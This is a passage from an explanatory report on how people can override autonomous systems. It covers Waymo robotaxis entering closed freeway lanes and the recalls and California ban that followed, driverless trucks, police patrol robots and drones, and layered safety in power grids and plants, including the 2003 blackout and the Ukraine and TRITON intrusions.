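Most driverless cars observe the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks then label the objects that the sensors detect. A line of cones is an order to keep out of the space behind it, so the software has to recognise the separate cones as the boundary of a closed lane, rather than as individual obstacles to steer around. American guidelines allow crews to space cones along a closed lane up to two feet apart for each mile per hour of the speed limit. At 65 miles per hour, the gap can be 130 feet (about 40 metres), or eight car lengths, which is wide enough for a car to drive through if its software only avoids solid objects.

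To obey a closure sign, the software has to read it, work out which ramp or lane it refers to, and give it priority over a stored map that shows the road as open. A company can mark planned closures on the map beforehand if the road authority publishes them accurately, but not closures that a crew sets up after a crash.

Microphones on the outside of a car can pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The software estimates the siren's direction from differences in when the sound reaches each microphone, which are at most about six thousandths of a second for microphones two metres apart. Wind noise makes this harder at freeway speed. Cameras can look for flashing lights, but they need several frames to tell them from steady ones. The car then has to choose the right response, which is to let an ambulance pass, pull over for police who want to stop it, or stay behind a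 patrol car that is holding back traffic.

### Hand signals and orders that last

To follow a hand signal, the software must first pick out the officer from other people in the road, usually by clothing and position. It then estimates where the officer's arms are, tracks them for a second or two and matches the movement to a gesture such as "stop" or "come through". It also has to work out whom the officer is addressing, since one arm may hold back one line of traffic while the other waves another line through. The software must also retain the order once the officer is out of view.

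Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall 13 days later with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A recall of this kind is a software update that doesn't require taking cars to a workshop.

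Deciding how long a driverless car should obey an order to stop after it loses sight of the officer is difficult. If the order expires after two seconds, the car will enter the junction when a passing lorry hides the officer for three, but if it never expires, the car will block the junction after the officer has left. A human driver would probably edge forward until the officer came back into view.

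Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus folded away its stop sign.

Waymo updated the software that autumn, but its cars went on passing stopped buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update. But the faulty software had been in use for only about 11 weeks, while the update had been in place for a year, so it could have made violations less frequent without stopping them.

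### Entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo gives its account of the first freeway incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it wrote and NHTSA published. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the autumn figures from a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | The car drove past a ramp closure sign |
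| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Cars drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | San Francisco Bay Area | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed off with cones |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. All six cars in Phoenix had entered work zones planned in advance, so better information could plausibly have kept them out. But in the Bay Area a month later, Waymo cars drove between traffic cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that had its fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver.

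The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo changed its software again on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars drove into a coned-off section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these entries to 5 November, before the software change. The later date is more credible because it comes from Waymo's own filing, and it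 means the change did not prevent further entries.

In the same period, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It noted that the entries had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they detect and respond safely to work zones and emergency vehicles.

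Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities, while continuing tests with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of the month Rivers reported that Waymo still had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban.

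Waymo's figures are not enough to tell whether the June software helped. The company listed 13 entries into work zones over 38 days in spring and 11 into closed lanes over 40 days in autumn, when it had more cars. These two categories may not be quite the same. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles the cars drove in either period, or how many closed lanes they passed correctly.

All 13 entries in spring happened on three days, so some of the cars probably reached the same closure and failed in the same way. This is a common-cause failure, but if the first of seven cars reports within a minute that it is among cones, the company can reroute the other six. The rerouting would need to be automatic, since a car at 65 miles per hour covers more than a mile in that minute.

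### Failing to recognise a closure and giving it too little weight

In the recall report, Waymo said its cars entered work zones in the spring because the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Someone watching from outside the car may not be able to tell which fault occurred.

In a simplified example, a driverless car has to choose between staying in its lane behind a swerving vehicle and moving into a lane closed by cones. Its planning software gives each path a penalty and takes the path with the lower one. Staying has a penalty of 50. The penalty for moving is the software's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty its designers set for entering a closed lane.

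| Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty set for a closed lane | Resulting penalty for moving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | Stays in its lane |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | Enters the closed lane |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | Enters the closed lane |

In the second row, the car fails to recognise the closure. In the third, it recognises the closure perfectly, but its designers set the penalty too low. Better recognition would fix only the second row. A penalty above 50 would fix the third row, but fixing the second this way would take a penalty above 125. That may be why Waymo changed both recognition and priorities. A very high penalty might make the car brake hard in fast traffic, or hit something, to avoid an empty lane with a few cones beside it.

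The car in the third row detects the closure and drives in anyway, which is what people usually mean by ignoring an order. It does so because of a priority that engineers set and can change, and it has no aim of its own that the closure would frustrate. Waymo's filings contain no evidence that the software was trying to avoid being stopped. To check which fault occurred, engineers could replay the car's recorded sensor data through the software and look at the probability it assigned to the lane being closed. If that probability was close to 100% and the car still entered, the software recognized the closure well enough, but the penalty for entering a closed lane was too low.

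### A roadblock that moves

The highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where a crew can clear debris or deal with a crash. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a video of the incident in which the Waymo tried to pass two patrol cars in the fast lane. When an officer swerved in front of it, the Waymo tried to drive around the patrol car.

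A traffic break has no sign and no fixed boundary. At any moment the patrol car occupies only one lane, and the others look open. Software that predicts other vehicles' movements a few seconds ahead could treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle changing lanes, and the normal response is to overtake. The order becomes clear only from the car's weaving over a longer time. Hogan's first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car because he could guess what the officer wanted.

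This explanation is plausible, but neither Waymo nor the DMV has published what the car's software detected. The software may not have identified the patrol cars as police, or it may have identified them but had no rule for this situation.

A rule never to overtake a police car with its lights on would have worked on Interstate 280, but at a crash scene it would leave a robotaxi stuck behind a parked patrol car while an officer waved everyone past. A better rule might apply only to police cars that are moving and crossing lanes. Police could also notify the company electronically before a traffic break begins, but they may not have time, and the message would have to reach every car nearby.

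Hogan points out that officers and road workers may assume that the road behind a traffic break is empty. A car that gets through could reach people who are not watching for traffic. Even a car that is good at avoiding pedestrians may not be able to brake in time if someone standing in a live lane steps out from behind a broken-down lorry.

### Driverless trucks after a fault or lost link

Few driverless trucks run on public roads, and most of those in the United States are in the south. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer, who was not there to drive, in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer. Another company, Kodiak, started on private roads in the oilfields of west Texas, where there is much less traffic and there are few police.

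A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and be more than 20 metres long, so it needs a lot of room to stop out of the way. A truck that develops a fault at 65 miles per hour and slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, takes 29 seconds and about 420 metres to stop. If the nearest shoulder that is wide enough is 1.5 kilometres away and the truck slows to 45 miles per hour to get there, it must drive with the fault for 75 seconds, so its steering, brakes and sensors need enough spare capacity to work for at least that long.

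Some faults, such as a large air leak on a heavy truck, leave no such choice. Air pressure holds the truck's spring-operated parking brakes off, so losing it applies them. This keeps the truck from rolling away like the ore train in Western Australia, but it can also leave the truck standing in a traffic lane.

An Aurora truck can keep driving after it loses its data link, because the company's remote staff only advise it. But if police phoned Aurora to have the truck stopped, the company could not pass the message on. Designers can let such a truck continue to its depot, with nobody able to redirect it, or make it pull over after a set time. Pulling over works badly on a long stretch without mobile coverage, because every truck on the route would stop there.

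### Traffic stops and inspections

A police officer stops an ordinary truck by following it with lights and siren on. A patrol car directly behind a driverless truck's trailer may be hidden from the truck's sensors until it pulls out to one side, because developers usually mount the sensors on the cab, as trailers are swapped between trips. This makes detecting the siren more important. Once the truck stops, nobody is in the cab to explain where it is going, show its papers or switch off the engine, so the officer has to reach someone at the company.

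Routine inspections also rely on a driver, who presses the brake pedal on request while an inspector checks the brakes from underneath. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors and companies, has designed an alternative for driverless trucks. Specially trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves, and the truck then signals to roadside officers that it has passed, so it does not have to stop at inspection stations. Officers can still stop a truck that looks dangerous.

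Checking driverless trucks at the depot avoids needless stops, but the company's own staff do the checking, and a tyre or brake that was sound at the depot can fail 200 miles later. California's DMV requires heavy driverless trucks to stop at the highway patrol's weigh stations, so officers can still look at them on the way. It also requires 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before a company can apply to operate commercially.

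A million miles of driving should include many work zones and some police stops, so it could show a good deal about how a truck handles them. It would show very little about fatal crashes, because large trucks in the United States have fewer than two per 100 million miles. Even a driverless truck ten times as dangerous would have about a four in five chance of completing the million miles without a fatal crash.

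### Warning triangles or flashing beacons

When a truck breaks down, federal rules give its driver ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a freeway they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to place them. At 60 miles per hour, a support crew would have to start within ten miles of the truck to arrive in time, so a 240-mile route would need 12 crews on standby.

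In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then developing trucks as well as taxis, asked federal regulators to let them use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The regulators refused at the end of 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be as safe. Aurora went to court, and in October 2025 the government granted it a temporary waiver.

Beacons come on at once, when the danger to other drivers may be greatest, and nobody has to walk along a freeway to place them. On a straight road at night, an approaching driver could see one from far away.

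Triangles are better than a beacon where the truck is hidden. Suppose a truck has stopped just past a bend, and a driver at 65 miles per hour can see it only from 80 metres away. An alert driver braking hard needs about 114 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. The furthest triangle stands 61 metres behind the truck, so if it also becomes visible from 80 metres, the driver has 141 metres to stop. A beacon helps only if its light shows round the bend. A company could reduce this risk by making its trucks avoid stopping just past bends and crests when they still have a choice.

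A fair test of beacons would include bends and crests as well as straight roads. It would also compare beacons with warning triangles as drivers actually use them, since a beacon that always works may be safer than triangles that some drivers set out late or not at all.

### What videos and incident reports can establish

There are far fewer public records of driverless trucks failing to follow orders than of driverless taxis doing so. California had allowed driverless vehicles since April 2018, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026), but excluded heavy trucks until April 2026, so its older records contain none. Federal reporting rules cover crashes, so a company need not report a truck that drives past a worker's stop sign without hitting anything. Aurora, like the other companies that Senator Markey questioned, refused to disclose how often its remote staff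 step in. The small number of known failures may therefore mean that the trucks follow orders reliably, that few of them are on the road, or that few failures are reported.

A single video can still matter. NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo and school buses after a media report of one incident, in which a car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. The Interstate 280 video is good evidence that the car tried to pass the patrol cars and that an officer had to block it. It cannot show what the software recognised, whether remote staff were involved, or how many traffic breaks other Waymos had handled correctly.

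Recall reports add dates, numbers and a stated cause, but they include only what the company found and chose to describe. In the June report, Waymo wrote that it restricted freeway driving after considering the listed entries "and other events", which it did not describe, so at least thirteen incidents contributed to that decision. According to Potter, Waymo also called the November incidents "largely isolated", while the DMV called the entries recurring. The dates support the DMV's description better, although Waymo's would have some support if its cars entered only a small share of the closures they passed.

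Regulators could estimate how many events everyone has missed by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 20 entries into closed lanes and road crews report ten, five of which are also on the company's list. The company has found half of the entries that the crews saw. If it also found half of those the crews missed, there were about 40 in total, and 15 of them are on neither list. However, the most alarming entries are likely to be on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher.

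## Police cars, drones and robots

The officers running the traffic break on Interstate 280 had no control over the Waymo that tried to pass them. Police forces are acquiring their own driverless machines, which they direct from a control room. So far these machines mostly watch, record and issue warnings, while officers decide whom to stop, search or arrest.

### Patrol vehicles and ground robots

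In October 2025 the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled a self-driving patrol car called PUG, short for Police Unmanned Ground vehicle. It has cameras, a number plate reader and a drone. *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reported that a deputy would ride in it for at least the first year. In January 2026 it was still not active in the field, according to WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026). During the pilot, a trained officer sits behind the wheel. In a later phase, a deputy elsewhere could take over and drive it remotely.

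Dubai's police put a driverless patrol vehicle into service at Global Village, an entertainment park, in October 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that a command centre can monitor and control the vehicle remotely. Ali, in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, describes the DPR2, an upgraded version that the police displayed in November 2026. It looks for wanted faces and number plates, and for fights, thefts and people carrying blades. When it detects any of these, it alerts the police operations room, where officers decide what to do.

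Beijing began testing 15 self-driving patrol vehicles on public roads in January 2024, according to China Daily's *Self-driving police patrol vehicles tested on public roads in capital* (2024). The Beijing government's *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025) reports that one district had 18 of these vehicles by March 2025, working alongside 15 crewed cars and two robot dogs. In Hangzhou, wheeled robots 1.88 metres tall stand at junctions, gesture in time with the traffic lights and tell e-bike riders to put on helmets. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they move between preset positions without remote control, though police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

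Other forces are at an earlier stage. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless cars that would follow preset downtown routes, as Wardwell and Wilkinson (2026) report in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?*

| Machine | Who steers | Who can stop or redirect it | If its link drops | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade PUG | Officer at the wheel during the pilot | That officer; later also a remote deputy | The officer is still on board; no public plan for driverless use | Cannot pull over cars or issue tickets |
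| Dubai DPR2 | Software | Command centre | Not public | Maker says its robots are unarmed |
| Beijing patrol vehicles | Software | Not public | Not public | No reported weapon |
| Hangzhou traffic robots | Software | Police, through a central platform | Not public | Unarmed, no power of arrest |
| First-responder drones | Software, or a remote pilot | Remote pilot | Usually return and land | No weapons without federal permission |
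| Bomb-disposal robots | Officer, by remote control | The same officer | Depends on the model | Normally none, with one exception in Dallas |

The gaps in the fourth column matter because the link often carries more than orders. Beijing's vehicles send their alerts over the 5G network. If they also receive orders over it, a vehicle that kept patrolling after losing the network could not report a crime or be told to stop.

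### Drones sent ahead of officers

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop dock after an emergency call and sends back video before officers arrive. American police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The digital rights group EFF found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had such waivers by February 2026, although not all had started a programme.

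The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes these flights as usually "semi-autonomous". The pilot chooses where to send the drone, and the software can fly it there. In March 2026 the manufacturer Skydio announced that 12 agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, had permission for one pilot to operate up to four of its drones at once. According to DroneXL (2026), the pilot can take manual control of any one drone with a click, or order all of them to pause, descend or return. But while the pilot flies one by hand, there may be nobody watching the other three.

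A Skydio drone returns by itself if it loses its link. FAA's *Instructions for the Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* requires agencies applying for a waiver to state the drone's lost-link timeout and whether it will then continue, hover or return. For a separate class of public safety flights, which excludes first-responder programmes, FAA's *Part 107 PSO SO Checklist* limits the timeout to five seconds. A drone flying at 45 miles per hour covers about 100 metres in that time.

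Stopping a drone's motors in the air endangers anyone underneath. The FAA generally requires a police drone heavier than 0.88 pounds (400 grams) to carry a parachute when it flies over people, except in life-threatening emergencies or when its model meets the standards for such flights.

### People who cannot refuse

A person scanned by a police robot has not agreed to the scan, cannot switch the robot off and may never learn that it flagged them, whereas someone who distrusts robotaxis can take a bus. The police can override the robot, but if it flags someone wrongly, this helps the person only if an officer notices.

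Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when it searches a crowd for a few people. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a patrol robot in an evening and two of them are wanted. If the software recognises both and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it sends 22 alerts, and 20 of them are about innocent people. Public descriptions of the DPR2 give no error rate. The maker of Hangzhou's traffic robots says they are more than 95% accurate. When those robots make a mistake, a cyclist usually gets an unnecessary reminder, but the same error rate in detecting knives could send armed officers after many innocent people.

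Cancelling a false alert is also an override, and everyone who has acted on the alert has to hear about it. In October 2025 an AI system connected to the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers then handcuffed a 16-year-old student.

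Someone stopped by mistake can explain this to a police officer, but a robot needs some way to connect people to an officer. One example is the help button on a patrol robot that the Hong Kong Police Force has tried out at a border crossing. In Huntington Park, California, in 2019, a woman pressed the emergency button on a police patrol robot to report a fight, and the robot told her to step out of the way. The button was not yet connected to the police department, and calls went to the manufacturer.

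### Disobedient machines and obedient ones

If a patrol robot keeps driving towards a crowd after its operator orders it to leave a square, the operator can stop it with a button that works independently of the robot's software. The button doesn't protect protesters if a commander unlawfully orders the robot to follow the organisers of a peaceful protest and record everyone they meet, and the robot obeys, because the people who gave the order control the button.

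An override protects the public only from a robot that disobeys. Part of the protection against unlawful orders has traditionally come from police officers, who can refuse to carry them out, complain about them or testify afterwards, though they do not always do so. If one operator with 20 robots replaces 20 officers, only one person remains who could refuse, complain or testify.

Designers could build machines that cannot carry out certain orders. For example, a drone could be built so that it cannot fly over a protest without a code from a judge. But then police could not send the drone if somebody started shooting in the crowd and the judge could not be reached. Having an outside body keep records that police cannot edit avoids this problem, but the records reveal misuse only after it has happened.

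According to EFF, leaked footage from San Francisco police drones showed how easily they could watch innocent people for minutes without their knowing. EFF doesn't suggest that the drones malfunctioned. It wants residents to have a say in whether police buy drones at all, because rules on how to use them come too late for anyone who objects to police having them.

### Armed robots

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police killed him with an explosive that they placed near him using a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. Officers made every decision, so the killing was not autonomous, but it showed that police could turn an ordinary robot into a weapon within hours.

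San Francisco's police later sought a written policy for such cases. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. After protests, the board reversed the decision a week later.

The United States still has no general ban on arming police robots. Smart Cities Dive reported in 2025 that legislators in Massachusetts, New York and California had introduced bills to restrict armed drones and robots, but that New York's would not stop the police from using them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024 because it would "prohibit beneficial law enforcement use of such devices." A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission.

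Police make two main arguments for arming robots. A robot keeps officers away from a gunman, so they don't have to risk being shot. A robot that is already inside a building could also end an attack before an armed team gets in.

Civil-liberties groups reply that distance also weakens the justification for killing. Unlike an officer facing a gun, who may have to shoot in self-defence, an officer watching a screen is not in danger and has more time to negotiate. That officer also sees only what the camera shows, and an explosive can kill a hostage in the next room. The need to keep officers at a distance justifies sending in a robot with a camera and a telephone as much as one with a bomb. Speed is a stronger argument when a gunman is still killing people, but a robot driven in from a police van may arrive no sooner than the officers.

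Critics also expect police to use armed robots more widely over time. Drones offer some evidence for this. Police first promoted them for dangerous situations, such as those involving an armed suspect. But an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, cited by EFF, found that many flights responded to low-risk calls, including some about loud music. Armed robots are far more controversial than camera drones, so their use might not spread in the same way.

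### What the police's own figures can show

No public report describes a self-driving patrol car ignoring an order from its operators. This is weak evidence that such cars are reliable, because few are in service and police forces do not have to publish the cars' failures. The FAA requires agencies to report drone incidents but not to regularly report their flights, so outsiders cannot readily calculate the rate of incidents per flight.

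Most of the published results come from the forces and companies that run the programmes. Hangzhou launched a patrol unit of robot dogs, drones and unmanned vehicles on 25 March 2026. Two days later, the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou deploys first AI-powered patrol unit at West Lake* (2026) reported that police said the unit had "significantly improved response efficiency". Beijing claims that its mixed fleet is three times more efficient than traditional patrols, but it has not published a definition of efficiency, and the fleet includes 15 cars with officers in them.

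The figures for Hangzhou's traffic robots are more specific but hard to reconcile. In late June, the Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reported more than 25,000 warnings from 15 robots since 1 May. The manufacturer put the total at more than 170,000 by 20 August. If both counts run to about the day of publication, the robots gave roughly 420 warnings a day at first and 2,800 a day afterwards. Yet the manufacturer also credits them with helping to cut two of the main violations by more than 40%. The robots may have worked longer hours or started to detect more kinds of violation, or the method of counting warnings may have changed. Reuters interviewed the manufacturer but could not verify its figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to Reuters' questions.

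Police in Oceanside, California, found that a drone pilot programme halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). A reduction is plausible because drones fly over traffic. But if the police count a drone's arrival as the response, the figure doesn't measure how soon an officer could help someone who was bleeding.

The nonprofit Policing Lab paid for the development, deployment and communications support of PUG, Miami-Dade's autonomous patrol car (Ballou, 2025, *Miami-Dade Sheriff’s Office Launches Nation’s First Autonomous Patrol Vehicle*). The group forecasts that the car could patrol for 8,000 hours a year, and its managing director believes the car could deter 20% to 30% of crime where it patrols (Government Fleet, 2026, *PUG*). In *When the patrol car drives itself*, police captain Cardona describes a 12-month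 pilot that will measure deterrence, response times, officer safety and public trust. However, Policing Lab planned six months of community events followed by six to 12 months of testing in a closed area. On that schedule, the pilot would end before the car had patrolled any street by itself, so it could not measure whether autonomous patrols deter crime.

A convincing test of deterrence would take much longer. If a district has ten burglaries a month and the car prevents a quarter of them, researchers would need about 22 months with the car and 22 without it to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect, because monthly totals vary so much by chance. With ten such districts and a car for each, they would need a little over two months with the cars and the same without them. Researchers should choose at random when each district has its car. They should also count burglaries that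 residents report rather than offences the car detects, because the car's cameras can raise recorded crime even when actual crime has not risen.

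## Power, water and industrial plants

A power grid, waterworks or chemical plant is harder to take out of service than a faulty patrol robot, which police can replace with officers. People need its output all the time, and an abrupt stop can cause damage. Engineers therefore protect these systems in layers, so that if one layer fails, another can still prevent an accident.

### Layers of protection

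OT Security Notes (2026), course notes on operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment), lists the usual layers in order. The table applies them to an invented example, a heated vessel in a chemical plant that normally runs at a pressure of 8 bar.

| Layer | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | The heater is too small to raise the pressure quickly | The size of the equipment |
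| Basic control | Software adjusts the heater to hold 8 bar | Sensors, software and the heater's controls |
| Alarms and operators | An alarm sounds at 10 bar, and an operator turns the heater down | A working alarm and somebody who responds |
| Safety instrumented system | Separate equipment cuts off the heater at 12 bar | Its own sensors, logic and switch |
| Physical relief | A spring-loaded valve opens at 14 bar and lets gas out | A spring |

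Engineers rate the safety instrumented system by the integrity levels described earlier. It must be separate from basic control, because a shared sensor that wrongly read 8 bar would disable both. The later layers are also cruder. An operator who turns down the heater may save the batch, while the relief valve releases gas that the plant must then burn off or contain.

At a waterworks, the first layer of protection might be a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. On a grid, generators follow demand automatically, operators watch for overloaded lines, and protective relays open breakers to disconnect a faulty line. But disconnecting a line doesn't remove the demand it served. The power flows through other lines instead and may overload them, so automatic protection can spread a problem as well as contain it.

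### Where AI enters and where engineers keep it out

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Those near the equipment mostly involve predictive models, which are used to look for early signs of a fault, forecast when a machine will need maintenance or advise operators. Large language models are usually used in the business offices, where they may process data exported from the plant.

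Direct control is less common in the guidance's examples, though some modern local controllers run small models that balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Suppliers are also building AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. In 2018 Google announced that a machine-learning system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. On-site software checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could return to conventional control at any time.

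The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. Other kinds of AI may also fail to meet the certification rules for safety equipment or respond too slowly for a control loop. The guidance doesn't separate established uses from potential ones, so readers can't tell from it how many plants already let AI control anything.

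The examples that Sharma and Pursiainen collected for energy, water and digital infrastructure are robots that inspect equipment such as pipelines, pylons, dams and undersea cables. These are much easier to override than a controller, because an operator who grounds an inspection drone delays the inspection but doesn't interrupt the electricity supply.

### The 2003 blackout: alarms that failed silently

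On 14 August 2003, parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 pm, its alarm software stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements. The operators got no notice that the alarms had stopped. They missed indirect clues, such as the failure of several remote terminals, and assumed from the lack of alarms that the grid was working normally.

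1. At 2:41 pm the main computer running the alarms failed. The system moved its programs to a backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
2. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main computer by 3:08. Their checks showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.
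3. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44% of it.
4. Neighbouring utilities and power plants phoned to report trouble. The operators doubted them, because their own screens showed nothing wrong.
5. At 3:42 an operator told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating.
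6. At 4:06 a fourth high-voltage line disconnected, and within about six minutes the failure had spread across the region.

The operators had nearly two hours to act, but they missed the first step of an override, which was noticing the problem. The backup computer did not help because it inherited the fault along with the program. A watchdog that checked only whether the computers were running would also have missed the fault, at least after the restart. A better check would be for the system to send itself a test alarm every minute and display the time of the last one. The Task Force points out that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not.

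The Task Force also modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had deliberately cut off 500 megawatts of customer demand, and then another 500, around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41. The results indicate that this would have kept the fourth line in service, which is why investigators said the company could have prevented the blackout (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*). The combined 1,000 megawatts is less than 2% of the 61,800 that the blackout eventually cut off.

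Even if FirstEnergy had known about the problem, it might not have been able to respond in time. It had few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control, and its emergency plan relied partly on sending people out to switch breakers. The third line went out only 36 minutes after the first.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, blames the decisions of people and organisations and objects to naming a tree or an alarm processor as a cause. That is partly fair, because somebody should have cut the trees and trained the operators, who had never practised an emergency on a simulator. But better tree-cutting would have prevented only these faults, and the operators would have been just as unaware of the next one.

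### Ukraine in 2015: orders from intruders

On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the systems that three Ukrainian electricity companies used to operate their substations, and opened the breakers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that about 225,000 customers lost power. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

The breakers worked properly, but intruders were operating them. The intruders also locked the companies' operators out of their workstations and disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so even an operator who regained a workstation could not have closed the breakers from the control room.

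*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the training institute SANS, reports that at least 27 substations were disconnected, and probably more. The three affected companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but about two months later they were all still running with restrictions.

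Manual operation worked because staff could operate the breakers without the central computers. E-ISAC notes that the attack affected only a small share of Ukraine's consumers, so the case is good evidence only that people can restore a few dozen substations by hand. Restoring several hundred would take many more crews, or much longer.

CISA also concluded that emergency plans should assume the control system is working against safe operation. Many plans assume that a failed system goes dead. If an intruder controls the screens, staff following a plan that starts with checking them could make things worse. They need a reading from another source, such as a gauge on the equipment or a phone call to a colleague standing next to it.

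### An attack on the last automatic safeguard

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they installed malicious software on the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The software contained errors, and when several controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the intrusion while looking into the shutdown.

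The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says there were two such shutdowns and alleges that the intruders wanted the plant to be able to run unsafely while appearing normal. These claims come from an indictment, and no court has tested them.

Disabling a safety system causes an accident only if something else also goes wrong. Such systems do not control the process directly, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted in an alert, quoting an American analysis. Suppose a plant exceeds its limits once in ten years, and its safety system fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the two are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 years. An intruder who controls both the control system and the safety system can make them fail at the same moment, so the calculation no longer applies. Only physical protections, such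 as the relief valve, would remain.

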